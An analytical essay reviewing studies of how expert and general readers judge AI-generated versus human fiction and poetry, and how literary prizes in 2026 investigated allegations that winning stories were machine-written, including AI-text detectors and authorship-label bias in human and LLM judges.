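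General readers hardly agreed with one another. When a pair included an excerpt from a prompted model, two general readers would pick the same winner about 55 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.08), against roughly 77 per cent for two experts. Their average preference for the machine's writing is still reliable, because 19 of them judged every pair. But some may have read carelessly. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people need three or four minutes to read two 450-word excerpts. They also required a written reason for each choice, which probably caught more of the careless readers.

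### Easy to follow, or too easy

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed these reasons, using the same 28 writers and a smaller panel of 131 general readers. It counted the majority verdict on each pair, which usually makes a lead look bigger. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the models had only a prompt, but after fine-tuning they preferred the machine text in 62 per cent.

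General readers often chose an excerpt because it "flows well" or was "easier to follow". They called writing moving or beautiful without explaining what made it so. One reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for long sentences, so the reader may have been objecting to Wallace's own style. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted the text more often. Pay may explain some of that difference, since experts earned $75 for ten quality comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour.

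Experts sometimes picked out the same detail independently. In an imitation of Annie Ernaux, a working-class narrator watches a confident girl eat yogurt in a restaurant. Two experts preferred the version in which the narrator simply admits not having known what yogurt was, and both objected that the other version explained too much. Readers can check this objection by comparing the two excerpts.

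On another pair, though, an expert and a general reader disagreed about the same feature. One excerpt, told in a voice full of internet slang, was about a man named Kant who comes out as gay in a defensive group email. The expert liked the slang because it suited the character. The general reader had to read the passage twice and preferred the plainer version. Better perception can't explain their disagreement, because both had noticed the unusual voice.

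In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for differences in what readers prefer by combining five collections of human and machine stories from earlier experiments, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. They measured 17 features, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of emotion. For each reader, they trained a small program to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and recorded which features it relied on.

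A program that wasn't told who was an expert sorted the readers into two groups, one mainly of general readers and the other mainly of experts. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability best predicted the first group's preferences. These readers seemed to like elaborate sentences as long as the text was easy to read. Variety of topics, sentence rhythm and the handling of emotion mattered more to the second group. Literature students were split between the two.

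This fits the reasons that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected, but the comparison has a serious weakness because the general readers and the critics read different stories. The general readers were 68 business students, who compared film synopses by ordinary people with synopses by BART-large, a small older model, and favoured the machine in 58 per cent of comparisons. The six literary critics compared GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron and favoured the machine in 13 per cent. A feature can predict readers' choices only if the stories differ in it, so the split between the two groups may partly reflect the different kinds of story they read. Marco and colleagues could check this by having the students and the critics exchange collections.

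Experienced readers can also differ among themselves. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) gave 58 readers of Japanese fiction the openings of 25 stories, each with four possible endings. Many of the readers were writers, editors or literature graduates. The endings were the original, one that ChatGPT-4 wrote from the opening alone, one it wrote from detailed instructions, and one that combined its work with a human author's. The readers ranked the endings in summer 2024 without knowing how each was written.

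Asano and Bastos gave 10, 7, 4 and 1 points for first to fourth place, so random ranking would give each kind of ending an average total of 137.5 points over the 25 stories. The combined endings averaged 145.0, the originals 139.6, the detailed-prompt endings 134.6 and the simple-prompt endings 130.7. The only clearly significant difference was between the combined endings and the simple-prompt ones.

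Asano and Bastos put more weight on the spread of scores, which was widest for the original endings and narrowest for the combined ones. They conclude that human writing attracts both the strongest enthusiasts and the harshest critics, while AI assistance produces something few people reject or love. This is plausible, and people in their two focus groups called the combined endings safe and not very original. But random rankings would mostly produce totals between about 104 and 171, and the real totals ran from roughly 106 to 169, so the wide spread for the originals is weak evidence of strong feelings. The focus groups are better evidence, but they had only seven members in all, too few to show how common such reactions are.

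### Had the experts learned to spot a machine?

The MFA-trained readers may have rejected the prompted excerpts because the writing sounded like a chatbot's. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts, 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changed the experts' preferences because it removed the habits that had made the text recognisable as AI-written.

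Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Pangram separated human from prompted excerpts almost perfectly, so its score was almost equivalent to a human-or-AI label. Among experts judging style, the odds of choosing an excerpt fell by a factor of 6.3 for each one-point rise in its score, which matches the odds ratio of 0.16 (1/6.3) for style in the table. The correlation therefore mostly repeats the finding that experts preferred the human excerpts, without explaining why.

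The researchers also measured three features of style. Cliché density accounted for about 16 per cent of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices, and all three together accounted for about 25 per cent. The rest could come from experts recognising a familiar machine voice, or from faults that nobody measured, such as thin characters. The cliché result fits both explanations, because a cliché is a sign of machine writing and also a fault in its own right.

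The experts' agreement about quality, measured by kappa, rose from 0.41 to 0.67 after fine-tuning removed the signs of machine writing. This suggests that they were doing more than spotting machines, because their agreement should have fallen sharply if they had relied mainly on those signs. They chose the machine's excerpt only 58 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, so they must have agreed about which particular excerpts were better, including many human ones. Recognising machine writing may still have influenced their judgements, which researchers could test by adding typical chatbot habits to human excerpts and asking experts to judge those too.

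A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers. Each received 15 pairs of excerpts beforehand. In ten pairs, another reader had preferred a machine excerpt to the writer's own, and in five, the writer had preferred a machine excerpt to a colleague's. One was "pretty horrified" because they had expected to be better at recognising AI. Another wondered, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A third worried that they had looked mainly for readability and so had chosen the easier excerpt over the more unusual one.

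That last worry is interesting because the general readers said they liked ease. Experts may rely on it too when they have to choose quickly between short texts. But the interviews can't show how often this happened. The researchers had selected pairs that the machine won, so the writers didn't review the many cases in which they had preferred the human's text. During the judging, nobody had asked them which excerpts they suspected were machine-written.

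### What readers take for human poetry

In a 2024 study described in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Porter and Machery asked people without expertise in poetry to say whether each poem was written by a human poet or by GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Asano and Bastos add that these readers rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty, which helped the poems seem human.

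*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports similar results. Participants rated each poem before guessing whether a human or a machine wrote it. They gave the machine poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 and the human ones 4.18. They also judged 61 per cent of the machine poems to be human, against 55 per cent of the human ones. The more participants liked a poem, the more likely they were to think a human had written it, and this link was no weaker among those who write poetry themselves. The study used only ten poems, so a different selection could easily change the averages.

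Knowing some poetry doesn't seem to help readers much in telling machine poems from human ones. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) reports that 16 readers who knew English poetry correctly identified about 45 per cent of the machine poems and 42.5 per cent of the human ones. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers of haiku relied on expectations about machine writing that were probably outdated.

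These studies make it harder to interpret an expert's remark that a text "sounds like AI". The expert may have recognised a habit of AI writing and disliked the text because of it, or may have disliked the text first and then decided a machine wrote it. Knowing poetry or writing it as a hobby also differs from MFA training. None of these studies tested how well a panel of established poets would judge current models' work.

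### The limits of a 450-word imitation

One pair of excerpts imitated Marilynne Robinson. The instructions supplied the content, so both excerpts contain a longing for a berry, a woman called Sylvie who has gone away, a statue and Lot's wife. The human writer's version is chatty and rather loose, with several phrases like "let's say", and as printed it has "a status" where the writer must have meant "a statue". The fine-tuned model's version describes the evening in a run of short parallel clauses, which an expert praised for their rhythm. A general reader of the same pair found another sentence in the model's version "very poetic". The model's excerpt seems better, but neither the model nor the writer had to invent the berry or decide that a lonely narrator would imagine a statue.

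Chiang's critics distinguished the large choices in a story, such as who falls in love, from the thousands of small ones about wording. This experiment tested only the small ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that choices of wording, syntax and voice are still creative, and that writers have always learned by imitation. The novelist George Saunders has said that students imitate other writers when they arrive on his writing course. Imitation is therefore a reasonable exercise for MFA students, though even those who do it well still have to find something to write about.

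The exercise also suited the fine-tuned models better than the people. Each human writer received 20 passages, although many would already have known the author's books. The models were trained on the complete works, on average 583 times as much text as the prompt contained. They were also trained to write passages from summaries, as the test required. Unsurprisingly, their advantage was greatest in style. The human writers were also doing paid piecework in someone else's voice, and one of them later described it as labour. The experiment therefore gives a fair idea of who writes better imitations under these conditions. It provides little evidence of how a fine-tuned model compares with Robinson, because the researchers left the original authors out of the quality contest in case readers recognised the passages or looked them up.

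Some of the good phrases in a model's imitation may be copied from the author's books. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the excerpts for copied wording and found little overlap with the originals. But *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a later paper, co-written by Chakrabarty, which reports that fine-tuning can make models recall copyrighted books word for word. When a critic admires a phrase in a fine-tuned model's imitation, it would help to search the author's books for it.

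Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, goes too far in doubting that it means much for "one orphaned paragraph" to be better than another. Editors reject stories after reading one page, and a paragraph full of clichés is bad wherever it appears. But a reader who sees only one paragraph can't judge some qualities. For example, the last line about Mara at her grandmother's window, with its door left open, might work at the end of a story that had given a door some significance earlier.

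A study of translation, *AI translation of literary texts is "fine* (2026), gives some idea of how longer texts might change the results. Avid readers compared human and machine translations of 8,000-word excerpts from recent books. Reading closely, section by section, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons, or 68 per cent. Reading for immersion, they preferred it in 19 of 30, which could be chance. They had trouble telling which translation was the machine's, but its quality varied more within a book. A single short excerpt can't show that unevenness and might come from a good stretch. Translation differs from writing a novel, though, because the plot and characters already exist.

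### Newer models and original stories

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment, with both kinds of reader, on current models. The closest thing for general readers is a quiz that the *New York Times* ran in March 2026, using Claude Opus 4.5. The newspaper gave the model five passages by well-known writers and asked for its own version of each, in its own voice. More than 86,000 people took part. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* lists the results:

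| Human passage from | Chose human | Chose Claude |
|---|---|---|
| *Blood Meridian* (Cormac McCarthy) | 50% | 50% |
| *A Wizard of Earthsea* (Ursula K. Le Guin) | 51% | 49% |
| *The Demon-Haunted World* (Carl Sagan) | 35% | 65% |
| *Wolf Hall* (Hilary Mantel) | 56% | 44% |
| "The Fish" (Elizabeth Bishop) | 52% | 48% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an overall figure of 54 per cent for the machine, but these five results average only 51. The machine's lead comes entirely from the Sagan passage, which is science writing, where many readers mainly want a clear explanation. The human writers were slightly ahead on the other four. Some people must also have recognised the famous passages, which probably helped the human writers.

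The post's author, who has no literary training, preferred the human passage every time and tried to explain why. McCarthy's judge says you might as well ask people what they think of stone as ask what they think of war. The comparison works in several ways, because stone also lasts, was here before people and is unaffected by their opinions. In Claude's answer to Le Guin, healers teach that curing a blight may curse a harvest three valleys away, and the post's author objects that nothing explains how. Another reader defended Claude's version of the Mantel passage, about a man who writes letters with several meanings at once, and found several meanings in it. These arguments are more useful than the percentages to anyone deciding which passage is better, though the post's author gave reasons only after choosing.

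Tests with original stories avoid the problem of imitation. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) names the psychologists Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg as the researchers behind a study of 1,682 adults published that year. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, each participant read one of six stories, three by people and three by a machine, and readers often rated the machine's higher. With so many readers, each story's score is precise, but three stories can't represent all human fiction, and a different choice of human authors might have reversed the result.

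In 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test in which he, three other established authors and GPT-5 wrote short stories on a set subject. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that three out of four readers preferred GPT-5's stories. The authors wrote in their own voices, which was fairer to them than having to imitate Robinson would be, but the test had only four stories on each side, the same weakness as the larger study.

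There is much less evidence from experts. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a professional screenwriter preferred a model's short-drama script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. Choosing at random would favour the model at least that often about three times in ten. Experts chose prompted models' prose 27 per cent of the time in earlier work, but that figure comes from models of 2024 and can't be assumed to hold now. Nobody has published a good replacement for it.

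### What the reversal proves about judgement

General criteria could explain why the experts changed their preference. If fine-tuning removed clichés and needless explanation, it removed faults, and a consistent judge should prefer the improved text whoever wrote it. But nobody in the experiment scored the excerpts against a list, and the general readers had criteria of their own. Most lists count both clarity and a distinctive voice as merits. The two conflicted in the passage about Kant's email, and a list wouldn't have told either reader how much weight to give each.

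The experts' high agreement supports the view that judgement depends on trained readers, especially because they still agreed after the obvious machine habits were removed. But it doesn't show that their training made them right, because they came from similar programmes, where students learn to dislike the kind of explanation that two of them criticised in the Ernaux imitation. One of the writers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that the sameness of AI prose was no different from the "homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs". Experienced readers who trained elsewhere, such as Japanese editors or reviewers of popular fiction, could judge the same excerpts. If they also objected to the explanations, workshop teaching would be a less likely reason for the experts' agreement.

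The gap between the groups only weakly supports the view that value depends on communities, because the 516 general readers weren't a community. They were college graduates with Prolific accounts, and they barely agreed with one another. Some may have been devoted readers of romance and others of Wallace. The researchers could learn more by asking people what they usually read and checking whether those with similar habits agree.

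The blind design deliberately hid who or what wrote each excerpt, which is what matters most to people who think the maker is part of what is judged. Some of them also claim that readers can feel the absence of a person in the words themselves. The results count against that claim, because even writers often couldn't feel it across 450 words. But the results don't affect Dutton's point about achievement, since much of what was good in the fine-tuned Robinson excerpt was Robinson's achievement.

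Several of the writers moved towards this view once they knew what they had chosen. They said that the value of writing lay more in the process, or in a person's way of seeing, than in polished sentences. This is consistent with their earlier praise for the sentences, because the experiment asked which excerpt was better written, and a reader can answer that honestly without wanting to read a whole book by whoever wrote the better one. One writer said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work" on the other side of it, but the experiment did not ask readers whether they cared about that.

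## Can a prize jury judge the text alone?

A literary prize goes to a person for a piece of writing, so its organisers have to care who wrote it even if the jury looks only at the words. In 2026 the organisers of two short fiction prizes investigated their winners after readers alleged that a machine had written the stories. They cleared the writers in both cases. The disputes drew attention to how juries reach their verdicts, which hardly anyone has measured.

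### From 7,806 stories to one

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize accepts unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words from adult citizens of Commonwealth countries. According to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026), a team of first readers chooses a longlist of 200. A panel of a chair and one judge from each of five regions then makes the remaining choices.

| Stage in 2026 | Who chooses | Stories left |
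|---|---|---|
| Entries | | 7,806 |
| Longlist | First readers | 200 |
| Shortlist | Panel of six | 25 |
| Regional winners | Panel of six | 5 |
| Overall winner | Panel of six | 1 |

The first readers therefore turn down more than 97 per cent of the entries. The Foundation says that at least seven people read each winning story, which is consistent with one first reader and six panel members. It doesn't say how many people read a story that misses the longlist.

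If only one first reader scores each story, a good story could easily be lost. Suppose that two first readers' scores would correlate at .55, like those of the fiction writers who rated students' stories for Kaufman, Baer and Cole. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve, and that a story's merit is the average score a huge number of such readers would give it. A story that ranked eighth on merit out of 7,806 would then reach the longlist about 70 per cent of the time. With the correlation of .31 that Diederich and colleagues found among their readers of student essays, it would get there about 40 per cent of the time. The average score of a six-person panel would be much more reliable (.88 or .73 at those two correlations), but the panel never sees the stories that the first readers have turned down.

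The prize's published rules cover length, eligibility, language and genre, but not what makes a story good. The judges give their reasons only after judging. Louise Doughty, who chaired the 2026 panel, said that the winners had believable characters, assured prose and something important to say. Some of the judges' comments on single stories are easier to check. Maxine Beneba Clarke wrote that the Pacific winner, "Second Skin", starts slowly and builds to a startling ending, and a reader can compare that description with the story. Sharma Taylor's description of the Caribbean winner's language as "precise yet richly evocative" is harder to check because it could apply to many stories.

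Prizes for published books work differently, because the author's name is on the cover. Makkai writes in *Book Prizes Don't Work How You Think* that she has judged six in eight years, including the Pulitzer Prize, whose fiction jury she chaired. The panel for such a prize reads many books, usually agrees on a shortlist and nearly always picks a winner. The Dutch researcher Anne Oerlemans obtained unedited jury reports from the ANV Debutantenprijs, a prize for first books. According to myScience's *Author background influences literary debut prizes* (2026), she concluded that juries assess the author as well as the book, which makes some authors less likely to win.

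### How consistent are juries?

Contest organisers were already worrying about unreliable judges in ancient Athens. In the Los Angeles Times' *His eyes are on the prizes*, the literary scholar James English says they drew names from urns, used more judges than they needed, and then threw out half the ballots.

English's book *The Economy of Prestige* (2005) is the best-known study of cultural prizes. Yagoda's *Eyes on the Prizes* summarises its view of an award as a transaction in which the giver and the winner both want things besides recognition of good art, such as fame or a better reputation. Scandal is part of how the system works, and the yearly rows about the Booker Prize have helped to make it Britain's main literary award. In a February 2025 interview with Rui, English, who had chaired the National Book Award's fiction judges in 2016, called prizes a "scandalous currency" because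 they give a writer both status and stigma. He also warned that prestige depends partly on celebrity, nationality and sales, so researchers shouldn't treat a list of prizewinners as a plain record of what critics admire.

Researchers have still learned from such lists. English compared novels on the shortlists of major awards with bestsellers. In the 1960s and 1970s, most novels of both kinds were set in the present. From about 1980, the shortlisted novels were increasingly set in the past, while bestsellers set in the past became rarer. Andrew Piper and Eva Portelance then compared the vocabulary of groups of novels and found 50 per cent more passages of "nostalgic" language in prizewinners than in bestsellers.

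A preference that lasts for decades can't be one panel's whim. But it doesn't show that the juries were right, because setting a novel in 1890 doesn't make it better. The judges may just share a taste, and publishers may have noticed which kinds of novel win.

English also describes a study in which Alexander Manshel, Laura McGrath and J. D. Porter looked at several hundred recent novels. Being shortlisted for a prize correlated quite strongly with the number of academic articles about a novel and with how often it appeared on college reading lists. This is less reassuring than it would be if the professors had chosen independently, because a prize is one of the reasons people study a book.

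None of these studies shows whether a second jury, given the same books, would have picked the same winner. A few famous cases suggest it might not. Leypoldt recounts in *Understanding Literary Value Requires Institutional Ethnography* that the Pulitzer jury chose Thomas Pynchon's *Gravity's Rainbow* in 1974, but the advisory board overruled it and gave no fiction prize that year. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* won neither the National Book Award nor the National Book Critics Circle Award in 1987, then won the Pulitzer after her supporters campaigned publicly. People remember these cases because they are unusual, so we can't infer from them how often juries disagree.

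### The Commonwealth dispute

The Foundation announced its five regional winners in mid-May 2026, and the British literary magazine *Granta* published their stories online. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad. In it, a poor farmer obsessed with another woman plans to kill his young wife by tricking her into falling down a well, but the plan fails.

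On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies innovation and AI, posted that the story looked entirely machine-generated. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes what followed. Readers pointed to the story's dashes (about 28 in 3,385 words) and to how often it describes what a thing is not before saying what it is. Others shared results from the AI-text detector Pangram, which also flagged stories by two other winners.

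This was weak evidence. People used dashes and negations long before language models learned both from them. If people had written all 7,806 entries, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would still wrongly flag about 78 of them. A low score wouldn't prove that a person wrote a story either, because in the experiment with MFA-trained writers, Pangram missed nearly all the prose from models fine-tuned on one author.

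Some writers objected to the story itself. Marlon James, who won the Booker Prize, asked people to forget AI for a moment and consider that a story had won with the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Kevin Jared Hosein, a regional winner in 2015, thought the metaphors did nothing for the characters. These complaints would be just as strong whoever wrote the story. Another reader can go to the text and disagree, perhaps by arguing that the image of sunrise over a sink suits a story about people with so little.

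Sigrid Rausing, the publisher of *Granta*, said in a statement that the magazine's editors had no control over which stories won. *Granta* had shown the story to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but also picked out passages that didn't fit this conclusion, including a paragraph about an acre of land. Rausing acknowledged that such criticism might reflect the AI's own bias, and kept the stories online until the Foundation had decided. Rausing doesn't mention testing Claude on stories whose authorship was already known, and without such a test we can't tell how reliable its opinion was.

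The Foundation first answered that it had to rely on trust until somebody developed a reliable test. It then spent a month on a review, and Farook (2026) announced the result on 22 June in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*. The reviewers didn't use detectors, because of concerns about artistic ownership and the consent of writers whose work was unpublished, and because detectors can't provide conclusive evidence on their own. They talked to all five regional winners about how they had written their stories, and looked at working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. After consulting the judges, the Foundation was satisfied that the winners had not used AI to write their stories.

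On 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. Doughty called the story "original, poetic and deeply moving". By Nazir's account, reported in Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he went through six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone. He had only a few lines of text at a time, so he refined each line before moving on. This method might well produce the polished, self-contained sentences that some readers found suspicious.

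*Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* (Dancey-Downs, 2026) reports that *Granta* had meanwhile decided to stop entering publishing partnerships in which it has no editorial control. That decision makes sense even though the Foundation cleared the winners, because a magazine that publishes a story it didn't choose has to answer for someone else's taste, whoever wrote it.

### The Caine Prize

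The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar allegation in October, when an article by Vauhini Vara in *The Atlantic* alleged that the 2026 winner might be AI-generated. The story, "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, had first appeared in *The Shallow Tales Review*. Yu notes in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that the article relied on Pangram, which had flagged almost the entire text, and that Kundizeza denied using AI and said he had drawn on his family's experiences.

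The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October and reported on it a month later in a statement on its *Press* page. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine. An independent digital forensics investigator examined the metadata of his drafts, the stored record of when and how someone worked on each file. Four Word documents from before the final submission represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza had started on the idea in April 2025 and finished in June, after a lot of correspondence with the poet who inspired the story. The review found no evidence that he had used generative AI, and the trustees confirmed the award.

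Kundizeza said he was relieved and that the allegations had been unnecessary. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, adds that some people on social media had asked whether Black authors were being unfairly targeted. Two cases aren't enough to answer that, but it is reasonable to ask about both the detectors and the people who decide which stories to test.

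For 2027 the prize has introduced an AI policy and several new rules. Publishers must make a declaration about AI for every story they submit, and every shortlisted writer must make one too. Judges will get guidance on how to assess and raise concerns, and the prize will publish its procedure for dealing with them. The published procedure is probably the most useful change, since an accused writer will at least know what evidence to keep. Declarations won't stop anyone who is willing to lie, but they make clear what the prize is asking.

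### Do these prizes reward a formula?

Some critics thought the Commonwealth dispute revealed a problem with the prize whether or not anyone had used AI. Lina Abushouk argued that institutions so firmly expect postcolonial fiction to have a dense atmosphere and landscapes of labour and poverty that a language model could reproduce such fiction convincingly. She also complained that the judges' decorative praise had no connection with the sentences on the page.

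Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, tested the charge by rereading every winning story since 2012. Kejera had been shortlisted in 2020 for a story about a Gambian woman who meets her country's former dictator at an American airport and wonders whether to punch him. Kejera reread the winners out of worry that this story might have been chosen for being "formulaically postcolonial".

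Most of the stories are literary fiction with little plot, in which characters stop to reflect, and many are about longing for someone far away. Nearly all make their general subject clear in the first two paragraphs. Kejera suggests that this is because a prize's first readers, who are often volunteers, have to get through hundreds of stories quickly, so they favour the ones they can judge early.

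But Kejera found too much variety to call the stories formulaic. "A Day in the Death" (2014) moves backwards from the suicide of an opium-addicted worker in Singapore. The 2016 winner, "Black Milk", is about a bird who takes the form of a woman. "Margot's Run" (2025) is set on the day the British are due to leave Guyana, when a woman chases off a demon that has come for her newborn child. However, only one science fiction story has ever won.

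This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the winners are interchangeable. Kejera has an interest in the result, and another reader might give more weight to the reflective characters and the longing. A bigger problem is that nobody outside the prize can read the thousands of stories that lost. The winners show the entrants' taste if the losing stories were just as reflective, but the judges' taste if those stories included a lot of comic crime. The Foundation could find out by comparing a random sample of rejected entries with the longlist.

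### Contests that admit machine writing

Some competitions avoid these investigations by letting people use AI. Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award has done so for years, and its AI-assisted winners on Yu's list date back to 2022. That year Kamome Ashizawa used a model to produce 101 stories in three weeks. Most were largely machine-generated, but Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story.

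For the 2026 award, the organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries (23 per cent) as partly AI-made. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI at some point. If AI use made no difference, three or more of the four winners would have used it about 4 per cent of the time. This does not establish that AI helped, because the organisers may have learned more about how the winners worked than about how other entrants did. "AI-assisted" also covers very different kinds of work. For the top winner, "Genome Tower", the writer had apparently used a model only to invent the name of a disease. For "Erinnerung", the writer had ChatGPT produce material, then corrected its muddled pronouns and broken logic and changed the ending.

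The 2024 contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is the most informative, because its head judge wrote down what the panel expected beforehand. Students could enter stories by a person, a machine or both, and had to document their process in a separate file that the judges didn't see. Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, recalls that the three literary scholars on the panel immediately started talking about man against machine, bringing up the chess computer Deep Blue and John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. They expected that machine stories might be clunky, but they also hoped for a literary version of "move thirty-seven", the move by the program AlphaGo that astonished the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

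People wrote 16 of the 41 entries alone, machines wrote four alone, and people and machines wrote 21 together. The judges made notes independently, then met to discuss their lists and add up their scores. All four machine stories ranked in the middle. All three judges felt certain that "Being Ashore Is a Trap" had involved a lot of AI, but a student, MingXin Du, had written it without any, over 15 to 30 hours. Nobody found a story with the kind of unexpected originality that AlphaGo showed in its move 37 against Lee Sedol. Most of the stories, by people and machines alike, followed a familiar pattern that ended in a lesson and a clear resolution.

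The winner was "Stargazers" by Rachel Chang, a story narrated by a robot. Chang asked Claude 3 Sonnet what a robot would find interesting about the stars, built the plot on its answers and wrote a draft in a mix of Chinese and English. The model translated the draft and expanded some descriptions, and she revised the result. The robot was a clever choice because a slightly mechanical voice suits a narrator who isn't sure it has feelings.

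The contest had only three judges, and most of its entrants had been writing fiction for less than a year, so it is too limited to support Park's conclusion that telling human from machine writing is "virtually impossible". But the judges' mistake about Du's story matters for any prize. They took its odd prose as a sign of a machine, though original writers are also likely to write odd prose. The mistake did Du little harm because the contest allowed AI. If the rules had banned it, three judges who were certain might have disqualified the story.

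In October 2026 three French technology entrepreneurs announced the Prix Pascal, for unpublished fiction in French written with AI. The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026) reports that it had no jury and no declared prize money at that point, though the organisers planned to award it in mid-December. They said that "only the work itself matters". But Dancey-Downs points out that entrants must also submit their prompts and describe their process, so here they have to prove the machine's contribution. She thinks the prize sends the wrong message while writers are organising against machine-made novels. These disclosures could still help a jury reward skilful use of a model, if the organisers decide that is what the prize is for.

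### The same text under another label

Most of these contests try to keep information about the maker from the judges, and research shows why that matters. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, March 2023) reports two experiments in which everyone read texts by ChatGPT, but only some participants were told so. The others were told that a person was the author. The label made no clear difference to the ratings of 1,383 people who read short pieces about subjects such as the moon landing. But 1,342 people who read poems gave slightly lower ratings when they thought ChatGPT had written them, mainly for poems that used "I". The researchers suggested that people object when a machine describes experiences that seem distinctly human.

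That explanation was plausible, and the same team tested it in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), which covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. On average, people rated a text 6.2 per cent lower when they believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. That would lower a rating of 5 to about 4.7, a small drop that could still easily decide who gets onto a longlist with room for one entry in 39.

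The experiments, described in their *Online Appendix*, were much less successful at explaining the penalty. With prose stories, the first-person effect mostly disappeared. Stories about aliens suffered a smaller penalty in one experiment but not in the next. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty once but made no difference in two repeats. It didn't matter whether participants were asked to judge artistry or objective quality, and describing the AI as a tool that a person had used didn't remove the penalty.

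Raj and his co-authors think that the label lowers ratings because it makes a text seem less authentic. Texts rated as less authentic do tend to get lower ratings overall, but a reader who has decided to dislike a story may call it inauthentic for that reason. The experiments also ended in June 2024, and people may since have become more used to machine writing or more tired of it.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, added a condition in which the labels were wrong. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story about a man on a bus in 99 ways. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the named style, such as "Cockney" or "Science Fiction".

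| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Language models that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The models were swayed far more than the people, so anyone who uses an LLM judge should keep the author's identity out of the prompt. The models also had to give reasons, and these changed with the label. Under correct labels, they tended to praise the heavy phonetic spelling of the Cockney version in Queneau's book as authentic, and they chose GPT-4's milder version in 9 of 39 trials. When the labels were swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39, and one model called the Cockney version "nearly incomprehensible". Haverals and Martin didn't ask people for reasons, so we can't tell whether theirs would have changed too.

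One exercise banned the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. GPT-4 broke it nine times. People were no more likely to forgive this when the text was labelled as human-written, but the models were. Only about 30 people judged the exercise under each label, so this is at most a hint that a definite criterion can keep readers from being influenced by a name.

The original labels also named Queneau, who is famous, so respect for him could explain part of the effect. Haverals and Martin tried neutral labels on the models and got similar results, but they didn't test them on people.

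Whether it is a mistake to be influenced by an authorship label depends on what the reader is judging. A reader who sees a poem as an achievement has good reason to think differently of it after learning who made it, but that knowledge shouldn't affect a judgment about which text sounds more Cockney.

The swapped labels also show that a false suspicion of AI use can hurt a writer's chances. People chose the human text 52.2 per cent of the time when it carried Queneau's name, but only 38.5 per cent when they thought it was GPT-4's. A judge who reads blind but decides that a story "sounds like AI" may mark it down in much the same way, and anonymity rules can't prevent that. Suspicion may also make a panel less consistent. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that disclosing AI help lowered ratings of stories and essays and often made raters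 disagree more about the same text.

### Checking a jury

A jury can judge from the text alone whether an ending works, but not who wrote the story. Both reviews in 2026 had to turn to drafts and interviews for that. Prize organizers who care about authorship would do better to ask everyone on the shortlist for this evidence before announcing anything than to demand it from one writer after a public accusation. They could also preserve blind reading by withholding the evidence from the judges until they have voted.

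For the literary part of the job, a jury has some advantages over a panel of raters who each submit only a score. Its members can talk, so one judge can point out what another has missed. They read the best stories several times over weeks or months. They also have to give their reasons in public, and readers can compare these with the story, as Abushouk did.

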